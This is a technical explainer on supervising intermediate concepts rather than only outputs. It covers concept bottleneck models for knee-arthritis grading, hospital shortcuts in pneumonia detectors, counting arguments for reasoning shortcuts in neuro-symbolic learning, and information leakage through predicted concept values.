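# Supervising a model's intermediate concepts rather than only its outputs

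## What it means to supervise intermediate concepts

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples for which people already know the right answer. Usually, training compares only the model's output with the known answer and adjusts the model so that the two agree more often. In a smaller line of research, people also label some intermediate property of the example, the reason for the answer, or the steps that lead to it, and training rewards the model for getting those right too. Much of the appeal is the hope that a model that reaches its answers through the right properties will keep working in new conditions where a model that relies on something else would fail.

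Grading knee arthritis from x-rays illustrates the difference between supervising only a model's output and also supervising its intermediate concepts. Radiologists rate severity on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, from 0 (no arthritis) to 4 (severe), by looking for narrowing of the joint space, bone spurs and hardening of the bone under the cartilage. A radiologist preparing training data for a neural network can record only the grade, or can also record findings such as the size of the bone spurs and how far the joint has narrowed. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses 36,369 data points from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research collection on people at risk of the disease. Each data point has a grade and ten such findings.

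A *concept* is a property that people can name and that lies between the input and the answer, such as the finding "bone spur present". A *concept label* records whether, or how strongly, the concept holds for one example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, uses "concept" more broadly for any reusable unit of information, whether or not humans have a name for it. Annotators can label only the concepts that have names. *Outcome supervision* is training on the grade alone. *Internal supervision* is any training signal on what the network represents or relies on before it reaches the grade.

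### What a network learns from a label

A neural network turns an x-ray into a grade through a series of layers, each of which converts one list of numbers into another. The numbers that the hidden layers compute for a given x-ray are the network's *activations*, and nobody decides in advance what they stand for.

Training uses a *loss function*, a formula that expresses the gap between output and label as a single number. With squared error, a network that predicts 2.4 for a grade 3 knee incurs a loss of 0.6² = 0.36. The training procedure calculates how a small change in each of the network's weights would alter the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this over many thousands of images. Under outcome supervision, the loss does not depend on how the network arrived at 2.4.

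Concept labels add terms to the sum. In one version of their knee grader, Koh and colleagues minimized, for each x-ray, a quantity of this form:

(ŷ − y)² + λ · Σⱼ (ĉⱼ − cⱼ)²

Here y is the radiologist's grade and ŷ is the network's. Similarly, cⱼ is the radiologist's label for the j-th concept and ĉⱼ is the network's value for it. The weight λ sets how much the concepts count. The concept labels have no effect on training if λ is zero, but if it is very high, training will reduce accuracy on the grade for a small gain in accuracy on a concept such as bone spurs.

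A network trained only on grades may still learn to detect bone spurs, since they help predict the grade. Researchers check with a *probe*, a small classifier, often little more than a weighted sum, that predicts a property from the activations in one layer. They run labelled x-rays through the network and train only the probe. If the probe does well, the information is present in that layer. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not establish that the network uses the information. The information was also less complete in the knee case, where Koh and colleagues recovered the ten concepts less accurately with probes than by training a network on them directly.

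### Shortcuts and shifts

Supervising intermediate concepts matters because training data often contain an easier way to predict the label than the one we want the model to learn. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general, and hospital x-rays contain many of them. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a framework for detecting such shortcuts in medical images, gives the example of chest drains that serve as a proxy for a collapsed lung. Because the drain is a treatment for the condition, a network that looks for it will do well on patients whom a doctor has already diagnosed.

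Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how well a network can score by using a shortcut. They pooled chest x-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, with x-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They used the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the image, scored 0.861. Networks can easily learn this shortcut because x-rays carry traces of where they come from. A network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of images from both places.

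The pneumonia network trained on the pooled data scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. When the two training hospitals were scored separately, it reached only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH, so a good part of the 0.931 must have come from telling the hospitals apart. The Indiana score is rough because only 39 of those x-rays showed pneumonia.

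A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model trains on and the data it later meets, and it can be large even where nobody expects it. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* tested COVID-19 detectors on x-rays from a new hospital system and found that they lost half of their predictive performance. Drawing the training images from a single region did not fix the problem. Knee grading has suffered less. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning*, trained a grader on Osteoarthritis Initiative images and tested it on x-rays from a hospital in Guangzhou with different equipment. Accuracy fell from 70.3% to 66.1%. That probably understates the gap, because they kept only the 2,295 of 3,162 Guangzhou x-rays that two readers had independently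 given the same grade, and those knees are likely to be easier to grade. A drop like this need not come from a shortcut, since the patients, scanners and readers all changed at once.

### Where the signal can attach

Internal supervision can act on a layer of named concepts, the reasons behind a decision, written reasoning steps, or hidden activations. These targets differ in what the annotator must provide and in what the loss compares.

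To supervise intermediate concepts, developers set aside one layer of the network with one unit for each concept, such as bone spurs or joint narrowing. An annotator gives every concept a value on each training x-ray, and the loss compares each unit's value with the matching label. If the rest of the network computes the grade only from that layer, the result is a *concept bottleneck model*. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) points out that the labels constrain a unit's output but not how the features beneath it are organized, so a network can predict "bone spur" accurately from features that partly belong to other concepts. Labelling can also be partial or absent. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a spectrum that ends in methods with no concept labels, where the network forms its own concepts from the grades alone. Those methods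 spare annotators the work of labelling concepts, but people have less reason to trust the results.

An annotator gives a reason, or *rationale*, for one particular label. The radiologist might circle the part of the x-ray that justifies a grade of 3, or write a sentence explaining it. If the rationale is a circle, the loss uses a map of the pixels on which the network's prediction most depends, and penalizes dependence outside the circle. For a written rationale, the loss compares the model's explanation with the radiologist's. The circle constrains which part of the image the network uses, but not what it detects there. Relying on the map is also a weakness, since Barez and colleagues note that different ways of drawing such maps can give quite different pictures of the same prediction, and that some barely respond to changes in the network's parameters.

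Language models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model that reads knee x-rays might write that the inner joint space is half its normal width, that there is a spur on the shin bone, and that the grade is therefore 3. In *process supervision*, an annotator marks each of these steps as right or wrong. Commonly, a second model learns to predict the marks, with a loss on each step, and its predictions then serve as a reward for training the first model. Process supervision acts only on the text, so the marks do not establish whether the text matches the computation that produced the grade.

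The remaining option is to attach a probe to an ordinary hidden layer and let its errors train the network as well as the probe. An annotator labels some property of each example, and the loss compares the probe's prediction with that label. Koh and colleagues built a model of this kind for comparison, with an extra loss that made the last layer's activations predictive of the ten knee concepts. Developers can also do the reverse and train the network so that no probe can recover a property, such as which hospital an x-ray came from. Unlike a bottleneck's concept predictions, a probe's predictions are not used to produce the answer, so overwriting its prediction for "bone spur" does not change the grade.

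### Accuracy, inspection and reliability

People want three different things from supervising intermediate concepts, and they easily conflate them when arguing for it. The first is better accuracy on cases like those in the training data. The second is a model that people can inspect and correct. For example, a radiologist sees that the network has reported a bone spur, recognizes that it is really a smudge on the image, corrects the value and sees the grade change. Researchers call that correction an *intervention*. The third is reliable behaviour after a distribution shift, when new data differ from the training data.

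The pneumonia networks show that a model can be accurate without being reliable, and Zech and colleagues went on to produce this effect deliberately. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, with the same overall rate of pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When one hospital's pneumonia rate was roughly ten times the other's, the network scored better on new images from those hospitals than a network trained on balanced data, but the advantage did not carry over to images from Indiana. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on those from the training hospitals. Rebalancing the data was therefore enough to make the network reliable, without making it any more readable.

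A model whose concepts can be inspected may still rely on shortcuts. Suppose bone spurs are much more common among one hospital's patients. The unit for bone spurs can then learn to recognize images from that hospital's scanner, just as the pneumonia network did. The model's *concept accuracy*, the share of concepts it gets right, can still be high on held-out x-rays from the same source, so a radiologist would see an output labeled "bone spurs" that actually reflects the scanner. Koh and colleagues concede this in a footnote about skewed validation data, and they say they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

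Inspection can also conflict with *task accuracy*, the share of final answers that are right. If the list of concepts leaves out something the grade depends on, a strict bottleneck cannot use it. According to Barez and colleagues, newer designs recover the lost accuracy by letting extra information through the concept layer, but people can no longer fully read that layer.

### From attributes to bottlenecks

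Supervising intermediate concepts predates the dominance of deep learning. *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009) trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as "eyeglasses" or "double chin". A final classifier then compared the scores of two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person. This method reached 83.62% accuracy on a standard benchmark, with an error rate 23.92% lower than the previous best. *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) used a layer of 85 attributes to recognize kinds of animal from descriptions alone, without any training images of them. Networks trained end to end, from pixels to answer, soon overtook such systems. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reached 97.35% on the same face benchmark. Concept layers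 remained in use mostly where there were very few examples, and researchers came to believe that naming the concepts reduces accuracy. Koh and colleagues challenged this belief in 2020 with a method for converting any end-to-end network by resizing one layer and adding a concept loss. Their models for grading knee X-rays did at least about as well as the ordinary network.

### What a fair comparison requires

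DeepFace's 2014 win over the attribute system is weak evidence about whether concept labels help, because DeepFace learned from four million labelled face images and had a far more powerful architecture. Kumar and colleagues had already published a result hinting that the labels might not be needed. Their second system described faces by resemblance to reference people ("a mouth like this person's") and needed no hand-labelled attributes. It scored 84.14%, level with the attribute system within the margin of error.

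An experiment can show that internal supervision improves generalization only if it trains two models on the same images and the same grades, one with the internal signal and one without. Koh and colleagues include such a control, a standard model with the same architecture that ignores the concept labels. Their probe-style model is a useful second control because it receives the concept labels without the bottleneck. If it does just as well as the bottleneck model, the benefit came from the labels and not from making the model predict the answer from the concepts.

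It is harder to match the effort that goes into a concept-trained model and its control. Labeling ten concepts on 36,369 data points produces more than 360,000 values, and the labelers could have spent that time on something else. Kumar and colleagues bought over 125,000 confirmed labels from online workers for less than $5,000, but radiologists cost more. One alternative is to grade knee x-rays from the place where the model will be used. When Alkhatatbeh and colleagues trained their grader further on 1,606 graded x-rays from the Guangzhou hospital, accuracy there rose from 66.1% to 80.0% without any concept labels. If a concept-trained model beats only the lower figure, the result doesn't show that its labels were worth buying. But Koh and colleagues argue that a doctor who is already looking at an x-ray can add findings with little extra work, whereas a new x-ray may require a new patient.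 Effort also includes tuning, so if researchers try many values of λ and report the best, they should tune the control as thoroughly.

Performance has to be measured on shifted data that nobody used to choose settings, because a model that relies on a shortcut can also score well on familiar data. Concept labels are most likely to help when the relationship between concepts and grade stays the same while something incidental changes, such as the scanner. If radiologists at the second hospital give the same bone spurs a higher grade, even a perfect bone-spur detector will not help. This is a realistic concern, since Alkhatatbeh and colleagues report agreement between readers of 0.56 to 0.80 across studies, where 1 would be perfect.

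Few real datasets have concept labels, so few permit the whole test. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) therefore generate synthetic data in which researchers can control the choice of concepts and the quality of the annotation, which helps them work out whether a failure comes from the architecture or the data. A hospital cannot use this data to predict how large the shift to its own x-rays will be, however.

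## Why right answers do not fix the concepts behind them

Suppose a developer gives the knee grader a layer of ten named findings but trains it on grades alone. Any set of values in that layer that leads to the right grade produces the same loss. Even if every finding were simply present or absent, there would be 1,024 combinations of findings and only five grades, so many combinations must share a grade. The network can therefore learn the wrong combination without increasing its loss. This is a *reasoning shortcut*, a wrong assignment of concepts that still yields right answers on all training data. Unlike the pneumonia networks' reliance on the hospital, it can arise without any spurious correlation in the images.

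Much of the research on these shortcuts comes from neuro-symbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit logical rules. In the basic design, a network called the *concept extractor* reads concepts from the input, and a hand-written rule computes the answer from them. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes a car that must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the road. An extractor that classifies pedestrians as red lights makes the car stop exactly when it should. If engineers reuse that extractor in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance can drive into pedestrians. Testing how well the first car stops would not have revealed the problem.

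### Sixteen ways to be right

The exclusive-or of two bits is small enough to work through completely. Two images each show a 0 or a 1, and the answer is 1 if the digits differ (01 or 10) and 0 if they match (00 or 11). The extractor maps the two images to a pair of bits, the fixed rule computes an answer from that pair, and training compares only this answer with the correct one.

If the extractor can map each true pair of digits to any pair, the answer is right whenever the two pairs have the same exclusive-or. The pairs 00 and 11 can each be mapped to 00 or 11, and 01 and 10 can each be mapped to 01 or 10. These four choices are independent, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 mappings give perfect answers, but only one of them gives the true digits for every pair. Another maps matching digits to 00 and differing digits to 01, so its first unit is always 0, whatever the first image shows.

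If one network instead reads each image separately, with the same weights both times, it can map 0 and 1 to bits in only four ways. Two of these mappings assign the same bit to every image, so the answer is always 0, which is wrong for 01 and 10. The other two are the identity and the flip, which turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. Flipping both bits never changes whether they match, so no amount of training on answers can separate the flip from the identity. One labelled bit can separate them, because if an annotator records that a particular image shows a 1, only the identity fits.

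Changing the question about the same images can also rule out the flip, without any concept labels. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that the flip fails if the answer is the sum of the two bits, because 0 + 0 would come out as 2.

### How many labels it takes

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give the general count for an unrestricted extractor. Call one full combination of concept values, such as 01, a *concept vector*, and let n(y) be the number of concept vectors from which the rule derives the answer y. The extractor can send each of those n(y) vectors to any of the same n(y) vectors without changing the answer. The number of mappings with perfect answers is therefore

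Π n(y)^n(y), multiplied over all answers y.

For the two-bit example, this gives 2² × 2² = 16, as expected. If the answer is the parity of three bits (whether the number of 1s is odd), four vectors lead to each answer and the count is 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536. Only the intended mapping remains if each answer follows from a single concept vector, which is rare in practice.

Now suppose that annotators fully label m(y) of the vectors behind each answer. A labelled vector has only one permitted destination, while the rest keep all their options, so the count becomes

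Π n(y)^(n(y) − m(y)).

In the two-bit example, each labelled pair halves the number of possible mappings, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, so annotators have to label all four pairs. With three bits, labelling seven of the eight vectors still leaves three shortcuts alongside the intended mapping. Marconato and colleagues conclude that concept labels can dramatically reduce the number of shortcuts, but that ruling out all of them takes a lot of labels. The number of labels needed grows linearly with the number of possible concept combinations, which doubles with each added yes-or-no concept.

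These formulas assume clean data in which every combination appears. They also count combinations rather than images, so many labelled images of the same pair help no more than one. In their longer paper from the same year, Marconato and colleagues applied the count to a driving dataset with 21 concepts. Considering only the choice between moving forward and stopping, they got 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ mappings, a number with nearly 700 digits.

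A shortcut can exist without training finding it. To measure how often training does, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model on three-bit parity and on the sum of two handwritten digits, with every combination in the training data, until they had 30 near-perfect models of each kind. On parity, all of these models had learned a shortcut, and on addition the share ranged from 82.9% to 100%. When the extractor had to process each bit or digit separately, no model learned one. Flipping every bit doesn't work as a shortcut in three-bit parity, because flipping three bits always changes the parity. In the addition task, pairs of equal digits rule out shortcuts, because each sum can come from only one digit. For example, only 4 gives 8 when added to itself.

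### Other ways to narrow the choice

A *reconstruction loss* requires a second network to rebuild the input from the reported concepts. Two different concept vectors can no longer share a report, which lowers the count to Π n(y)!, or from 16 to 4 with two bits and from 65,536 to 576 with three. It also reduces the number of labels needed, because labelling all but one of the vectors behind an answer determines the report for the last one. Two labelled pairs are enough in the two-bit example, but three-bit parity still needs labels for six of its eight vectors.

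Processing each digit separately does not ensure that a model reads the digits correctly if the training data leave out too many combinations. Marconato and colleagues trained models to add digits on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. An extractor can then be off by five on every digit and still get all the training sums right. For example, it can read 0 and 6 as 5 and 1, which also add up to 6. In theory, labelling just the digits 4 and 9 rules out every incorrect reading that fits the training sums.

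The table shows how well the models learned the concepts. The F1 score combines the share of a model's reports that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and 100 is perfect. DeepProbLog computes the answer from the concepts with probabilistic logic, while the other two methods penalize outputs that break the rule. The entropy loss pushes the model to use all ten digits equally often.

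| Added to training on sums | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Labels and entropy | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No remedy worked alone, not even the labels, which should have been enough. Two of the methods scored near zero, which implies that they misread even the labelled 4s and 9s. The counting argument applies only when training fits every label perfectly, so it does not cover this case. The researchers had tuned their settings for accuracy on the sums, which may have left the concept loss too weak.

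Training on several tasks did better. With three pairs of digits (0 and 1, 0 and 2, 1 and 3), the concept score was zero for models that learned only the sums and between 37.6 and 78.1 for models that learned only the products. Models that learned both scored at least 98.3. A model can get all three sums right while reading 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4, but it would then calculate 0 × 2 as 1 × 1 and get 1 instead of 0. The difficulty is finding a second task that uses the same concepts in a different way.

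On real driving scenes, DeepProbLog trained only on action labels scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Some of that drop may be due to poor annotation, since many images lacked the labels needed to justify a left turn.

### Checking a task for shortcuts before training

Shortcuts depend on the rule and the data, so a developer can search for them before training. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat the search as a puzzle of giving each network output a concept name that the task's rules allow. Every solution other than the intended one is a shortcut. Their theory considers only one-to-one assignments, in which no two outputs share a name.

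Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. Showing that a task has a shortcut takes only one alternative solution, which is quick to check. Proving that no alternative exists is as hard, in the worst case, as proving that a logical formula can never be true, and computer scientists generally believe that no method does this quickly for every formula. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is thought to be harder still, and choosing the smallest set of fixes from a given list is NP-hard.

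The worst case may not be typical. On eight benchmark tasks, their solver took at most about half a second, although it stopped counting at 10,000 solutions. In the task with even and odd pairs, it found 35 shortcuts, not the 48 implied by Marconato and colleagues' published hand count. Only one of the 35, the shift by five, is one-to-one.

Takemura and colleagues also work out how many questions a developer must ask to identify the intended solution, where each question reveals what one output stands for. With k shortcuts and r concept names, the developer needs at least log_r(k + 1) questions, rounded up, and in favourable cases that is enough. In one of their examples, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3. The first and last must add up to 3, as must the middle two, which leaves eight solutions. If the developer learns that the first output stands for 0, the last must stand for 3.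 Two solutions then remain, and the developer can identify the intended one with a second question. In unfavourable cases, the developer has to ask about every output whose meaning differs between solutions.

The earlier formula made the need for labels grow linearly with the number of combinations because it lets the extractor treat each combination of concepts separately. Growth is only logarithmic here because one answer fixes the meaning of an output wherever it occurs, much as one labelled bit was enough for the shared network. This saving can still disappear. On the driving task with 21 concepts, the only repair procedure that succeeded had to fix all 21, though a full training set might need fewer, since the researchers represented that task with only a few synthetic examples.

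### When the model also learns the rule

So far, the rule that maps concepts to the answer has been fixed. A concept bottleneck model usually learns this rule, which creates more ways to get the right answers from the wrong concepts. In the two-bit example with an unrestricted extractor, letting the model choose the answer for each reported pair raises the number of perfect solutions from 16 to 168. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extend the theory to models that learn the rule in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. For the parity of the sum of two small digits, they count 64 shortcuts with a fixed rule and about 100,000 with a learned one.

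Their standard allows a model to reorder or rename its concepts, as the flip does, provided that its answer layer compensates. They prove that if a task has no shortcut in which each concept vector maps to exactly one other, then every model that fits the answers perfectly has the right concepts and the right rule by this standard. The proof requires that spreading probability over several concept vectors never makes the answer layer more confident, which holds for several popular designs.

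In an experiment on generalization, the researchers trained a bottleneck model to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, leaving out every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model can get all the training pairs right by reducing each digit to its parity and subtracting the second from the first, but that rule fails on the missing pairs. Without concept labels, the model's F1 score on those pairs was 0.01 out of 1. Labelling every concept in the training data raised it only to 0.40. It reached 0.97 when the researchers also trained the answer layer directly on true concepts and their answers. Correct concepts were therefore not enough to make the model reliable, because it could still learn the wrong rule for combining them.

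### Background knowledge in place of labels

General knowledge about how concepts relate might replace some of the labels. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, use an *ontology*, a set of statements such as "a traffic light is not red and green at once". During training, their method makes combinations of concepts that contradict these statements less probable but doesn't forbid them, so a mistaken statement cannot rule out the correct combination.

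This raised the concept F1 score on the sum of two handwritten digits to 0.498, compared with 0.267 for the best competing method. Nearly all of the gain came from the statement that the smaller digit comes first, which was true only because the researchers had sorted the pairs that way. Without that statement, the score fell to 0.260. An ontology helps when it supplies information that the answers don't, and someone has to know that information in order to include it.

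Song and Hoehndorf compare these methods with an "oracle", a model trained with full concept supervision. The oracle does not receive the true concepts at test time and has to work from the images like the other models. It scored 0.991. They also added what they call sparse concept supervision to a model without the sorting statement, and varied the weight of the concept loss. The concept score was 0.211 at weight 0, 0.282 at 0.1, and 0.895 at both 1 and 10. Concept labels did worse than the ontology at a weight of 0.1 but far better at 1 and 10. Because they varied the weight rather than the number of labels, these results do not show how few labels would be enough.

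When Song and Hoehndorf trained models on sums up to 8 and tested them on sums from 9 to 18, the oracle's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 25.9%, while no method without concept labels exceeded 2.9%. The likely explanation is that the training data did not cover the necessary digits. No pair with a sum of 8 or less contains a 9, and an 8 can appear only with a 0. Since the smaller digit comes first, the left image never shows a digit above 4. Concept labels identify the digits in the training examples, so they are little help with digits the network has never seen.

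### Where the argument loses its force

In digit addition, a model can learn the digits without concept labels under the right conditions. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a bottleneck model on sums alone, applying the same network to each digit separately, and it recovered the digits with an F1 score of 0.99. Song and Hoehndorf's models did much worse on the same task, probably because they could mix information from the two images and swap the digits without changing the sum.

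The review by Marconato and colleagues describes a more general guarantee for a shared extractor. It requires that, when all the inputs show the same value, the rule gives a different answer for each possible value. Sums meet this condition, but exclusive-or does not, since 00 and 11 have the same answer. When the condition holds, low error on the answers implies low error on the concepts. With two inputs, the bound on concept error shrinks only with the square root of the answer error, so cutting the answer error a hundredfold lowers the bound about tenfold.

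Pretraining can also restrict the extractor. If a network's features already separate x-rays with bone spurs from those without, and the developer trains only a simple layer on top, that layer cannot regroup the images freely. The counting formulas, which allow every regrouping, then greatly overstate the danger. According to the review, researchers have derived bounds on shortcut risk for pretrained extractors. The layer might still attach the wrong names to the groups, as the flip does, but a few labels would correct that. How well this works depends heavily on the features. On driving scenes, Song and Hoehndorf trained a small network on fixed features from an earlier model, and even their oracle reached a concept score of only 0.456.

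Complete labels remove the problem on the training data. Koh and colleagues' knee grader, for instance, was trained with labels for every finding, so it could not swap one finding for another without raising the loss, though its bone-spur unit could still respond to the scanner.

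## Concept bottleneck models and what their concepts carry

A full set of concept labels determines which unit of a network represents bone spurs, but not what other information that unit's value passes to the rest of the model. That depends largely on how developers train the part that predicts the concepts and the part that computes the answer from them.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues work with data triples (x, c, y). For a knee, x is the x-ray, c is the list of ten labelled findings and y is the grade. A *concept predictor* g maps the x-ray to predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x), and an *answer predictor* f maps those to a grade, ŷ = f(ĉ).

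In *independent* training, g learns to predict the concept labels, while f separately learns to predict the grade from the true labels. When the model runs, f instead receives g's predictions, which contain errors that were absent from f's training data. *Sequential* training fits g the same way, then fits f on g's predictions, so f can learn to give less weight to a finding that g often gets wrong. *Joint* training fits both at once, minimizing the error on the grade plus λ times the error on the concepts.

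As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. At lower values, training also adjusts g to reduce errors on the grade, so a unit's value can drift from the labelled finding wherever that makes the grade easier to predict. Koh and colleagues chose the λ with the best task accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high, which was 1 for knees and 0.01 for their other task, identifying birds.

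### What the bottleneck costs in accuracy

The bird dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds or CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour, as concepts. They measured bird error as the share of photographs assigned to the wrong species. Knee error is the root mean squared error in grades, on a scale from 0 to 3. They had merged the two lowest Kellgren–Lawrence grades, because radiologists had not recorded most findings for patients who never showed arthritis, and the concepts therefore could not tell those grades apart. The errors on held-out images were:

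| Model | Knee error | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Standard model, no concept labels | 0.441 | 0.175 |
| Concept labels as an extra loss, no bottleneck | 0.425 | 0.162 |

The joint model beat the standard model by 0.023 of a grade on knees, a small gain but larger than the variation between training runs. The model with concept labels but no bottleneck came within 0.007 of the joint model, too close to separate them. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the labels rather than the bottleneck.

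The bird results show the same pattern more clearly. A model trained with concept labels but no bottleneck had the lowest error, 0.162, compared with 0.175 for the standard model and 0.199 for the best bottleneck model. Forcing the answer through 112 attributes raised the error by more than the labels had lowered it. On this evidence, using the labels without the bottleneck is the better choice for anyone who wants only accuracy on data like the training set, but it leaves no concept values to correct.

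Concept labels also reduced the number of x-rays needed. A sequential bottleneck trained on about 25% of the knee data did about as well as the standard model trained on all of it. This approach needs fewer patients and x-rays but more annotation, since giving a quarter of the x-rays eleven labels each takes 2.75 times as many labels as giving every x-ray one. Concept labels helped little on the bird data, where the joint model was slightly more accurate than the standard one when data were scarce, and the other two bottlenecks did worse than both at every dataset size.

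### Why concepts can save data

Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation using linear regression. Suppose that x consists of d numbers, that k concepts are linear functions of x plus noise with variance σ_C², and that the answer is a linear function of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². A model's *excess error* is its mean squared error minus that of the best possible prediction from x.

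With n training examples and n large, the standard model has to estimate d weights from answers that contain both kinds of noise, so its excess error is about d(σ_C² + σ_Y²)/n. For an independent bottleneck, estimating the concepts from x contributes about dσ_C²/n, because only the concept noise interferes. Estimating the answer from the concepts adds at most kσ_Y²/n, because that step has only k weights. Dividing the bottleneck's excess error by the standard model's gives

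relative excess error ≤ ((k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With a twentieth as many concepts as inputs (k/d = 0.05), answer noise of variance 1 and concept noise of variance 0.1, the bound is (0.05 + 0.1)/1.1, or about 0.14. Because both excess errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, the bottleneck needs roughly a seventh as many examples to get equally close to the best prediction. Swapping the two noise levels raises the bound to 0.91, and the advantage nearly disappears. Concepts save data when they are few and annotators can judge them more consistently than the answer.

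The calculation favours the bottleneck by giving g and f separate sets of n examples each and by assuming that x affects the answer only through the listed concepts. It covers only new data from the same source, where both models eventually reach the same minimum error. It can therefore explain why a quarter of the x-rays might be enough, but not what happens at another hospital.

### Correcting a concept

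To simulate a radiologist who corrects the model, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted findings with the dataset's labels and recomputed the grade with f. They corrected the findings in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had helped most on validation data. Correcting two findings cut the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Correcting more could lower it further, since *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports an error of 0.16 when f receives the true values of all ten.

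The training scheme affects how well corrections work. The independent bottleneck was slightly worse than the others without corrections but best when all ten findings were corrected, as one would expect because its f was trained on true values. A joint model with λ = 0.01 got slightly worse when true findings replaced its own, because its f had learned to use values that no longer matched the radiologists' labels. Replacing the small three-layer network used for f with a single linear layer also made corrections less effective, although accuracy before correction was similar. Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

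Corrections were also harder to make on birds, because the sequential and joint models give f *logits*, unbounded scores that a further function would convert into probabilities. A label of "yes" does not correspond to any particular logit, so Koh and colleagues substituted a value near the top or bottom of the range seen in training. When they connected f to the probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error without corrections rose from 0.199 to 0.224.

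No radiologist or birdwatcher took part in these tests. Most of the knee findings came from a single reader, so another radiologist's corrections might match the recorded grades less closely.

### More than the concept means

The failed corrections at λ = 0.01 result from *leakage*, which is information about the answer that a concept's predicted value carries beyond what the concept means. Unlike a reasoning shortcut, leakage can occur even when the model gets every concept right.

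This is possible because a concept label takes only a few values, while the unit that predicts it can output any number in a range. Suppose the bone-spur unit outputs 0.90 for a spur in a grade 1 knee, 0.93 in a grade 2 knee and 0.96 in a grade 3 knee. All three outputs mean "spur present" and add little to the concept loss, yet f can recover the grade from the second decimal place. Joint training encourages this because it lowers the task loss, and a small λ gives any resulting concept error little weight.

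Margeloiu and colleagues tested for leakage by shrinking the bottleneck to a single finding. They trained a separate model for each of the ten findings and compared it with a predictor that received the radiologists' true value for that finding. The predictors given true values had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, since one finding is not enough to grade a knee. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, even though λ was the same as in Koh and colleagues' experiments. For one finding, the joint model's error was 0.44, compared with 0.80 for the true value, so a single number carried about as much information about the grade as a standard network extracts from the whole x-ray. Independent models stayed close to the true-value predictor, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only one of the three schemes that provides the intended benefits of a bottleneck.

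They also mapped the pixels that most affect each concept's unit. In both the independent and joint models, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that the learned concepts need not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. This evidence is weaker than the one-finding test. They concede that such maps may be ill-suited to concept models, and because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, a network can predict leg colour correctly by recognizing the species. A unit that did this would still mislead anyone who took it as a report on the leg.

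### Leakage without joint training

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) shows that sequential models leak even though the answer loss never reaches g and so cannot train it to encode the answer. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that contained no 4s or 5s. Every true concept label was therefore "no", and a predictor given those labels could do no better than 50%. But f reached 69% when given the predicted probabilities instead.

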